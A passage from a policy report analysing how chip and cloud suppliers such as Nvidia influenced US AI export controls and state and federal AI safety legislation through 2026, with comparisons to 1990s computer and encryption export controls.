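| 17 November | Nvidia unveils a board committee on export controls and says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |
| 19 November | The BIS rule takes effect |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang |
| 30 November | Nvidia announces that foreign neoclouds must use its location software |
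| 1 December | Two House committees question Huang in private for more than 11 hours |
| 3 December | The Senate Banking Committee questions him in public for about three hours |

Reports of the Senate hearing that call Huang chief executive are correct. Nvidia reinstated him as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect on 23 November, ten days before the hearing. The board's investigation continued, and Jones stayed on as chair.

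### What the November rule does

Export controls had mainly restricted where chips could be sent, so a Chinese company that could not import them could rent them in another country's data centre. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, mentioned reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together provide almost half of China's AI compute.

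The new rule also restricts exports based on the data centre's customers. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule just by not asking who the customers are.

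Compute counts as significant above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or 94 full servers of the usual eight chips. Based on the power use that Sastry and colleagues give for a large cluster, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt before cooling, which makes this a small installation by 2026 standards.

A cluster of 758 chips is also small for training. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for a well-run cluster, the chips would together perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. BIS therefore set its threshold far below the cluster size that a developer needs to train a leading model, and the rule will also cover many clusters that only run finished models.

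An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips between buildings. BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as one system. Suppose an operator has two sites in Malaysia and rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP and stays under the limit. If the operator links them, the total is 15.8 million and the exporter needs a licence. A Chinese company might still rent 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could work well for running many copies of a finished model.

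The control also applies after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence for the change. Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the control either. US export rules normally exempt some foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

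Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also made claims about whether past arrangements of this kind were legal, which Morrison Foerster considers "significant but contestable". Operators who thought their business was lawful may therefore have to defend the legality of old contracts as well as new ones. The rule has an exception for commercial recommenders, which seem to be the systems that choose which videos or products a user sees.

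BIS separately added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Exporters do not need a licence, but must report the shipment, if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and meets certain conditions.

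Microsoft could therefore receive chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian neocloud would need one for the same chips. The remote-access control would still apply if Microsoft rented large amounts of that compute to Chinese companies. The exclusion also doesn't help every American business in the region. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia servers, set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia earlier in 2026. If it sells to a Malaysian data centre, the sale would probably need a licence because the user is Malaysian.

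The rule also affects foundries, which already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless someone provided suitable evidence. BIS now accepts fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers it has not approved or authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. This should make it harder for an obscure design firm to order chips for Huawei, as two Chinese firms did at TSMC.

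Finally, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after announcing that it would. The repeal removed worldwide limits on sales, several licence exceptions, and the control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. BIS kept an exception that helps companies move chips and parts for manufacturing. It also kept its worldwide jurisdiction over AI chips under the foreign direct product rule, so it can still add restrictions for particular countries and customers.

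### Why it matters who wrote the rule

BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Other departments often comment on export rules, but an agency rarely announces that others wrote its rule. BIS still had to issue the rule because the Export Control Reform Act gives this authority to the Commerce Department, which BIS is part of.

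Nvidia's best contacts below the president were at Commerce, where BIS had written and defended the January policy on the H200. If the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the November text, those contacts were less useful while officials were choosing its definitions and thresholds.

The Treasury's involvement suggests that support for tighter rules had spread beyond the officials who had always wanted them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken part in the trade talks with China and had defended the H20 licences, so his department was not an obvious source of strict chip controls.

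The wording may also have a less flattering explanation. BIS may have wanted to distance itself from a rule it disliked, or the White House may have wanted to show Congress that a department under suspicion had not written the new safeguards. The Senate Banking Committee later authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). BIS did not explain the wording, and only drafting records could show the reason for it.

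Suppliers can still influence the rule through BIS, the agency they know best, because BIS has to apply it, whoever wrote it. BIS staff will judge licence applications, decide when data centres count as linked and read companies' comments. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising concerns with the agency directly or through trade associations, in particular about the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites.

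### What Congress wanted

Congress had begun to act well before the scandal. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. Mast's committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2.

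This would weaken Nvidia's most useful form of influence. Under the existing system, Huang needed to persuade the president and a few officials. Under the act, he would also have to worry about Congress, although both chambers would need to override a likely presidential veto to stop a sale. The bill would also help suppliers by making it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to friendly countries.

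The Chip Security Act would require chip companies themselves to verify the location of their chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association had attacked it as potentially infeasible. Huang's admission made that position harder to defend, because the industry could no longer claim there was little smuggling to detect.

The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. If they refused, the United States would apply its own limits to their companies' products through the foreign direct product rule. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron would lose sales. American toolmakers have mixed interests, because they want to keep their remaining Chinese business but also complain that foreign competitors can sell machines and services that American companies cannot.

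Such measures can pass faster as part of the annual defence bill than in separate votes. In July 2026, Senate leaders put chip measures into the fiscal 2027 bill over the industry's objections. Negotiators could still remove them at the next stage, as they did with the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Any measure that has not passed both chambers before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

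A law would also last longer than a BIS rule. The administration issued the November controls without waiting for comments, and a later administration could loosen them just as quickly. The H200 policy shows how far one agency can change export limits within a year. Nvidia therefore has more reason to fight the bills than the rule, even where their aims are similar.

### What Nvidia gave up

On 17 November, Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan. Nvidia made this decision itself. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November rule does not include the January policy that opened H200 sales to case-by-case review.

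The halt was politically useful and cost Nvidia fairly little. These sales had brought in about 2% of its revenue in the previous quarter, and China's own import limits already made future sales uncertain. Still, Huang had argued as recently as April that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, and the company stopped the shipments within a week of his departure.

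Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced its new National Security and Export Control Committee the same day. The committee has only independent directors. Jones said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

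Nvidia also began looking for a chief compliance officer. On 23 November it said this person would report to a committee of the board. By 30 November the plan was for the officer to report to the board and to Huang, the chief executive, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reporting partly to Huang makes the officer less independent of him, which matters because one of the company's problems was Huang's own relationship with a customer.

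Nvidia's most practical concession was to require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its location software. This extended earlier monitoring in Southeast Asia. Before Huang resigned, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia had therefore seen either a smuggling problem or a political one before the scandal peaked.

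On 30 November Nvidia also announced a new team for national security and global intelligence, and promised to implement the remote-access rule worldwide, which seems to add little because the rule already applies everywhere. The announcement came one day before Huang's first session with Congress, so he could tell lawmakers that the company had begun to fix its controls.

The software requirement could help or hurt the Chip Security Act's chances of passing. Lawmakers may decide that a law is unnecessary if Nvidia is already checking locations, or they may see the checks as proof that a law is practical. Because the scheme is voluntary for Nvidia, the company decides who has to take part, what counts as a suspicious result and whether to continue once attention fades. It also has to act against its own customers, which it did with Megaspeed only after learning of a federal investigation.

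### Did public attention reduce the suppliers' influence?

It clearly did in Congress, as Culpepper's theory predicts. By 3 December, chip smuggling was the subject of a televised hearing. Scott, a Republican, told Huang that it did not matter "how indispensable you or others think you are". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying about chip sales and asked why the government had let him put national security at risk.

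Huang's reputation had been one of Nvidia's main assets in Washington. At the hearing, senators of both parties questioned his judgement and honesty, and some wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. Huang conceded in his prepared remarks that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics (de Guzman, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Senators in Televised Hearing*). That is a weak defence, because he had spent two years advising a president on that subject.

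Huang's influence in the White House survived much better. Trump called him twice while he was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Trump wrote that the country needed Huang's leadership for the success of "the American economy" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Fear of a falling market helped Huang, and the publicity may have strengthened that fear. This fits the prediction that structural power should survive public attention better than lobbying does. That power got Huang his job back, but it did not get the November rule delayed or withdrawn.

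Public attention may not fully explain the rule. BIS announced it and brought it into force during the 11 days when Huang was not chief executive and Nvidia was without its best lobbyist. His absence may have mattered as much as the attention. The rule stayed in force after he returned, though, which makes this explanation less convincing.

Officials also had new information. An alleged link between a major customer and Chinese intelligence would lead them to expect a greater security benefit from a stricter rule, even if no voter had heard about it. The Megaspeed inquiry was already public in October 2025, but few politicians made an issue of it, and the administration loosened the controls two months later. This suggests that attention mattered in its own right, though the comparison is weaker because the spying allegation was not public in 2025.

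Some tightening was probably coming anyway. Scott said senators of both parties had been raising concerns about smuggling, intermediaries and remote access for several months. BIS had issued guidance about foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in May, and Morrison Foerster writes that companies had generally anticipated some of the November changes. Without the scandal, there was perhaps a 60% chance of a remote-access rule by mid-2027, though it might well have had a higher threshold or a longer transition for existing data centres. These are rough guesses, and the 60% should be higher if it turns out that drafting began long before November.

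### Which interests survived?

The table shows how the main groups of suppliers fared.

| Supplier interest | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip designers wanted no worldwide limits on sales | BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| American hyperscalers wanted to build in South-East Asia | They can get chips without a licence in the five countries if they meet the conditions |
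| Nvidia wanted permission to sell H200s in China | BIS left the permission in place, but Nvidia stopped shipping |
| Foreign neoclouds wanted Chinese customers | They need a licence to serve them above the threshold |
| Foundries wanted simple checks on new customers | BIS narrowed their options for unapproved designers |

American hyperscalers did best. They are large investors in the United States and hard to replace, while BIS can restrict a Malaysian or Singaporean neocloud without losing any American investment. The new rule may also help the hyperscalers by slowing their smaller competitors. Nvidia can still sell to both groups, but it needs more licences to sell to the neoclouds. If it has more orders than chips, it can send the chips to American buyers and lose little revenue.

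The exemption for American hyperscalers is what we would expect if suppliers had structural power, but security concerns could also have produced it. The US government can inspect records, impose fines and prosecute executives much more easily when a company is American, so a regulator with no interest in protecting hyperscalers might still have exempted them. Evidence that the hyperscalers asked for the exemption, and that officials granted it to protect the companies' investment plans, would be a stronger sign of supplier influence, but the public record does not yet contain any.

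## How have compute suppliers shaped AI safety rules?

Compute suppliers have avoided almost every safety duty that would have applied to them directly. They have been less successful in opposing rules on AI developers, and Congress has refused to stop states from making such rules.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each rent out computing power, build their own models and hold a large stake in another developer (Amazon and Google in Anthropic, Microsoft in OpenAI), so safety rules can affect them as both suppliers and developers. A rule requiring cloud companies to check on their customers would add to the costs of Amazon's cloud business. A law requiring developers to publish safety plans would cost that business almost nothing, and extra testing might even increase its sales of computing time, but the law would also apply to any Amazon model above its threshold. When one of these companies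 opposes a bill, the clauses it objects to are the best clue to which business it is protecting.

### The federal know-your-customer proposal

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. The rule would also have required them to report the use of their services for large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The commerce secretary could grant exemptions and restrict or forbid service to customers from particular countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that other industries already had similar duties (banks are one example).

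Companies had until 29 April 2024 to comment on the proposed rule, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Nearly a year later, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI rules, still described it as a proposal. The Commerce Department does not seem to have issued a final version.

The change of president explains only part of this. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for the training reports, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. But the identity checks originated in an order Trump signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term. His second administration could have finished that half of the rule without adopting any of Biden's policies.

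Lobbying may have helped to stop the know-your-customer rule. Trade groups for cloud and hosting companies complained about the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to providers with no such duty. Yet Microsoft had proposed know-your-customer checks in May 2023, along with licences for the largest AI data centres, so a determined official would have had a powerful ally. More likely, no senior official wanted the rule enough to finish it, which suited any supplier that opposed it. For Chinese customers, the remote-access export control of November 2026 now covers part of what the rule would have covered.

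### Computing clusters in California

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, mainly concerned developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, but it also covered operators of "computing clusters". The California Legislature's late text of the bill required operators to have written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train such a model. Operators had to identify the customer and assess what it intended to do. They also had to be able to shut down the computers the customer was using for training, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

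The bill defined a cluster as connected machines with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their ordinary 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, or half as many if the operator counts the faster 8-bit operations. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of 101,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Very few data centres were that large in 2024, so the section would at first have applied to a handful of sites, whose owners could easily afford the cost of the paperwork.

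The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google, still objected. In August 2024 it published a coalition letter that called the customer checks and "kill switch" requirements "intrusive and unreasonable". The coalition complained that operators would have to collect personal data and predict what a prospective customer meant to do (CCIA (2024)). It also objected to the duties on developers, comparing them to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with the engine. The coalition repeated both complaints in a second letter, which asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto (CCIA (2024)).

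Some of these objections were stronger than others. A cloud company already knows a good deal about a customer that spends $100 million, so the identity check would have added little. Predicting a customer's intentions is harder, especially if the customer rents computers for several purposes. A mistaken shutdown could also lead to a lawsuit, but the developer would lose only hours or days of work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Both industry and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised the privacy complaint (EFF (2024)).

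Business groups also argued that California should leave AI safety to the federal government. A coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce said in March that the federal government was already dealing with it (CalChamber (2024)). In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would duplicate federal work. For cloud companies this was a fair point at the time, because the Commerce Department's proposal was only months old. When that proposal stalled, they had no state or federal duty of this kind.

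Meta, Microsoft and Google opposed the bill, and each sent lawmakers a long letter about it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He did not single out the cluster section, but he did point out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This may suggest that he was worried about losing the industry, but it is weak evidence because governors often boast about local companies.

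Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later and has no duties for cluster operators. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, and protects employees who report risks. Legislators changed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, according to another California Assembly analysis, but Wiener had never put cluster duties in the bill. He may have expected another fight with the cloud companies, but he was also following an expert group that Newsom had convened, which recommended making developers more open about safety. As Hacker and Pierson warn, when a proposal disappears before anyone votes on it, it is very hard to tell who removed it.

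SB 53 kept CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. In 2024, a group of SB 1047's opponents complained that CalCompute had shrunk to "a mere feasibility study", according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The signatories included NetChoice, another trade group with Amazon and Google as members. Unlike most compute-based governance, public compute makes money for suppliers, because the state has to buy or rent the chips.

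### Weaker rules in New York, later rules in Europe

New York's RAISE Act applies to developers and puts no duties on the companies that rent them compute. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Trade groups for large technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She signed it that December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

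The industry gained from these changes, but they also brought the law closer to SB 53, which helps any developer that has to obey both. New York remained stricter in one respect, giving developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

In July 2025, ASML and more than 40 other European companies asked the European Commission to pause the EU's AI Act for two years, both for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The Commission refused within days, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed those duties to December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

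The companies therefore got 12 to 16 months instead of two years. The delay did not cover the main duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and matter most to Google and Microsoft as developers. The technology industry was spending about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, including about €7 million each from Amazon and Microsoft, according to a 2025 count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the rules were late, which gave the Commission another good reason for a delay. The US government was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. ASML's request may have helped, but it is unlikely to have caused the delay alone.

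### The attempts to override state laws

The industry's most ambitious goal in the United States has been federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from that summer's budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another Republican attempt that November. Each later proposal in Congress would have blocked fewer laws or blocked them for less time.

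| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | Override in the annual defence bill | Broad override | Negotiators left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband grants | Signed, but cannot repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three-year block on laws about AI development | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
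| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Sponsor revised it |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Stricter state laws survive | Full text not yet public |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed both the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. They offered the industry fewer state rules in return for some federal ones. The June draft would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

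Neither bill's main duties apply to companies for supplying compute. The June draft covered developers that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as covered developers. The FRONTIER Act uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A neocloud that only rents out chips could host all of those developers' training runs without having any obligations to the government under either bill.

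CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA is using Lindblom's argument to lobby, warning officials about the growth they would lose but giving them no way to check whether state laws would slow adoption that much.

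CCIA also fought individual state bills. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In Utah, a frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

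Other lobbies opposed the override throughout. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). On 19 November 2026 Trahan announced the change to "floor preemption", which lets states set stricter rules than the federal law but not weaker ones. CCIA had wanted a single national standard. A floor would leave large developers with much the same mix of state laws as before, plus a federal one.

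### The campaign groups lose at the polls

Trahan made that change 16 days after the midterm elections, in which the AI industry had tried to elect friendlier lawmakers. The largest network favoring light regulation was Leading the Future, which also wants a federal override. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the main donors. Anthropic heavily backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

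The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores's loss looked like a warning to other legislators, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending did not elect an opponent of regulation.

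After that the networks grew cautious. According to a pre-election analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. In South Carolina, its Senate candidate, Darline Graham, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Counts of Leading the Future's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

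Groups that favour stricter AI rules were well funded. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, attributes to them $44.4 million of the $72.3 million spent by AI-focused groups. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who will now go to Congress, while the Republicans it backed mostly lost. Gage warns that this record is weak evidence of what the money achieved, because most targets of the pro-regulation groups were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests.

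None of the donors Gage names is a chip or cloud company. Meta, which owns a lot of compute but is not a major cloud provider, has separately funded groups for state elections. The suppliers may have seen little reason to join an expensive public fight over rules that mostly bind other companies. They had more to lose in the local votes on the same day, when 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American data centre capacity.

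The results still weakened a threat that could have helped suppliers. Groups that punish legislators gain influence mainly when legislators fear them, as White (2026) argues in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* about the cryptocurrency groups that the AI networks copied. Hashim expects Congress to pass a tougher bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, perhaps one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats should not wait for the 2028 election. Any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

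### Why suppliers have less influence here than over export controls

Suppliers have had less influence over rules for developers than over export controls. Duties on cloud companies are an exception. Suppliers have escaped nearly all of them, but those proposals had few determined supporters and hardly any public attention. Culpepper's theory predicts that companies will do well in such conditions.

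One reason for the weaker record is that safety rules do not block sales. Nvidia could tell officials that every chip it was not allowed to sell in China was an order for Huawei, but a law on incident reports does not cost suppliers any identifiable customer. The industry can still argue that regulation will help China win in AI, but that argument depends on many guesses about how much a reporting duty slows a developer down. The federal know-your-customer proposal was different because it involved foreign customers, so suppliers could again argue that they would lose business abroad.

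A threat to leave is also less believable. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so a developer couldn't avoid the law by moving its office to Texas unless it also gave up its New York customers. Officials therefore have little reason to expect a large loss of investment, and developers control most of what officials do fear losing.

Export policy also has far fewer decision-makers. Jensen Huang needed to persuade only the president and a few advisers. On safety, the industry has to deal with Congress, the EU and 50 states, and winning in Utah did not help it in Connecticut. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. The industry wanted to override state laws, which required Congress to act. In December 2025 negotiators left both the override and the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed, out of the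 same defence bill. Congress's inaction therefore helped Nvidia on exports but hurt the companies that wanted an override.

AI companies also disagree in public, as they did over the GAIN AI Act. Over safety rules, some suppliers disagree with their own customers. Amazon and Google belong to a trade group that wants a single national standard, while Anthropic, which rents compute from both and counts both as investors, pays for a campaign for stricter rules. Legislators who hear from one leading developer that audits are workable have less reason to believe another that calls them ruinous. The disagreement helps them little with duties on cloud companies, because Anthropic's campaign concerns what developers should do and no comparably rich group has taken up know-your-customer checks.

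## How did earlier technology export controls fare under industry pressure?

American computer, software and satellite companies fought export controls in the 1990s. By 2002 the computer and software companies had won most of what they wanted. The satellite makers also won at first, but Congress reversed their gains in 1998 after a scandal, and they waited about 15 years for partial relief.

### Computers: the limit rose almost a thousandfold

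In the 1990s the US government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), much as it now rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). In early 1993 exporters needed a licence for computers above 12.5 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a $1,000 home computer. Computers rated at 195 MTOPS or more officially counted as supercomputers and faced stricter rules.

In September 1993 President Clinton announced he would raise the first limit to 194 MTOPS and the second to 2,000. Lobbyists had asked for exactly these figures, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). An alliance of 13 computer companies had been sending chief executives to Washington for six weeks. Ed McCracken, chairman of Silicon Graphics, raised the subject at a lunch with Clinton, and Clinton then sent his aides a note telling them to be bolder.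 Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, objected to the 2,000 limit, and the United States set 1,500 in 1994.

The table shows the later increases in the limit, using figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1996, the figures apply to civilian buyers in higher-risk countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
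|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The companies had a good technical argument. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), Podesta said that by autumn a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would exceed 2,000 MTOPS. Daley showed reporters a PlayStation that would have needed a licence under the old limits. A rise from 12.5 to 2,000 MTOPS in six years is a doubling about every ten months, so any fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary consumer goods.

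The companies also had structural power, because officials thought the armed forces needed a healthy commercial computer industry. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Washington Monthly, "The Pentagon needs [the high-tech industry] more than they need the Pentagon". At the 1999 briefing, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, said his department benefited from a strong industry. These statements are clearer evidence of structural power than anything officials said when they licensed Nvidia's chips for China.

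The argument about foreign competition was much weaker. In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the 1996 increase. Officials had relied on a Stanford University study that called computers of this power uncontrollable but gave no empirical evidence. Nobody had assessed what China or Russia could do with the machines. GAO found that foreign companies did not readily supply such computers to the higher-risk countries, and American makers told GAO they had lost no sales there to foreign competitors.

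The 2002 increase had an even weaker basis, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would, early that year, sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips, which together reached about 190,000 MTOPS. By May only Unisys was making one. Officials had taken the forecast from the industry, and Commerce told the auditors it lacked the resources to check foreign availability itself. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. Foreign competitors therefore faced tighter rules than the American companies that feared losing sales to them.

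The last two increases also had little to do with faster chips. When officials set the limit of 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, they expected the fastest mass-market chip that autumn to reach 6,100. The Itanium reached 6,500, only 7% more, but the limit rose almost sevenfold because officials switched their benchmark from an eight-processor server to a 32-processor one.

The best argument for raising the limits on computer exports was that buyers could get round any limit by linking ordinary computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) accepted much of this, reporting that such clusters had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). But clusters were difficult to run, and a Pentagon analysis in 2001 concluded that they did not match a single powerful machine. GAO also found that the president's August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military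 uses of computers below the new limit.

Technical change made some increases in the performance threshold unavoidable, and industry pressure helped determine their size and timing, but that pressure had limits. After an IBM subsidiary illegally supplied computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress passed a law in November 1997 that required exporters to give notice of large sales and presidents to justify each increase. The industry got the waiting period for an increase cut from 180 days to 60, which Baumgartner (2005) calls a partial victory in *Computer Export Controls*. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's main requirements.

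The control survived these fights but covered fewer and fewer machines. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops. President Obama later raised the limit to 3.0 on that scale, as he explained in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Regarding High-Performance Computer Export Controls*.

### Encryption: a limit on something anyone could copy

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. A computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, more than two years for 56 bits and about 10^22 years for 128 bits. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used keys of 40 bits or less, which intelligence agencies could break.

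Until 1996 the US government classed encryption as a munition. It then moved commercial products to the Commerce Department and eased the rules for those with "key recovery", a spare key that the authorities could obtain. Foreign customers had reason to prefer products without one. Computerwoche reports that in 1997 the American company RSA acquired a Japanese subsidiary that did not have to follow the American rules. Sun Microsystems announced it would sell a 128-bit product developed in Moscow.

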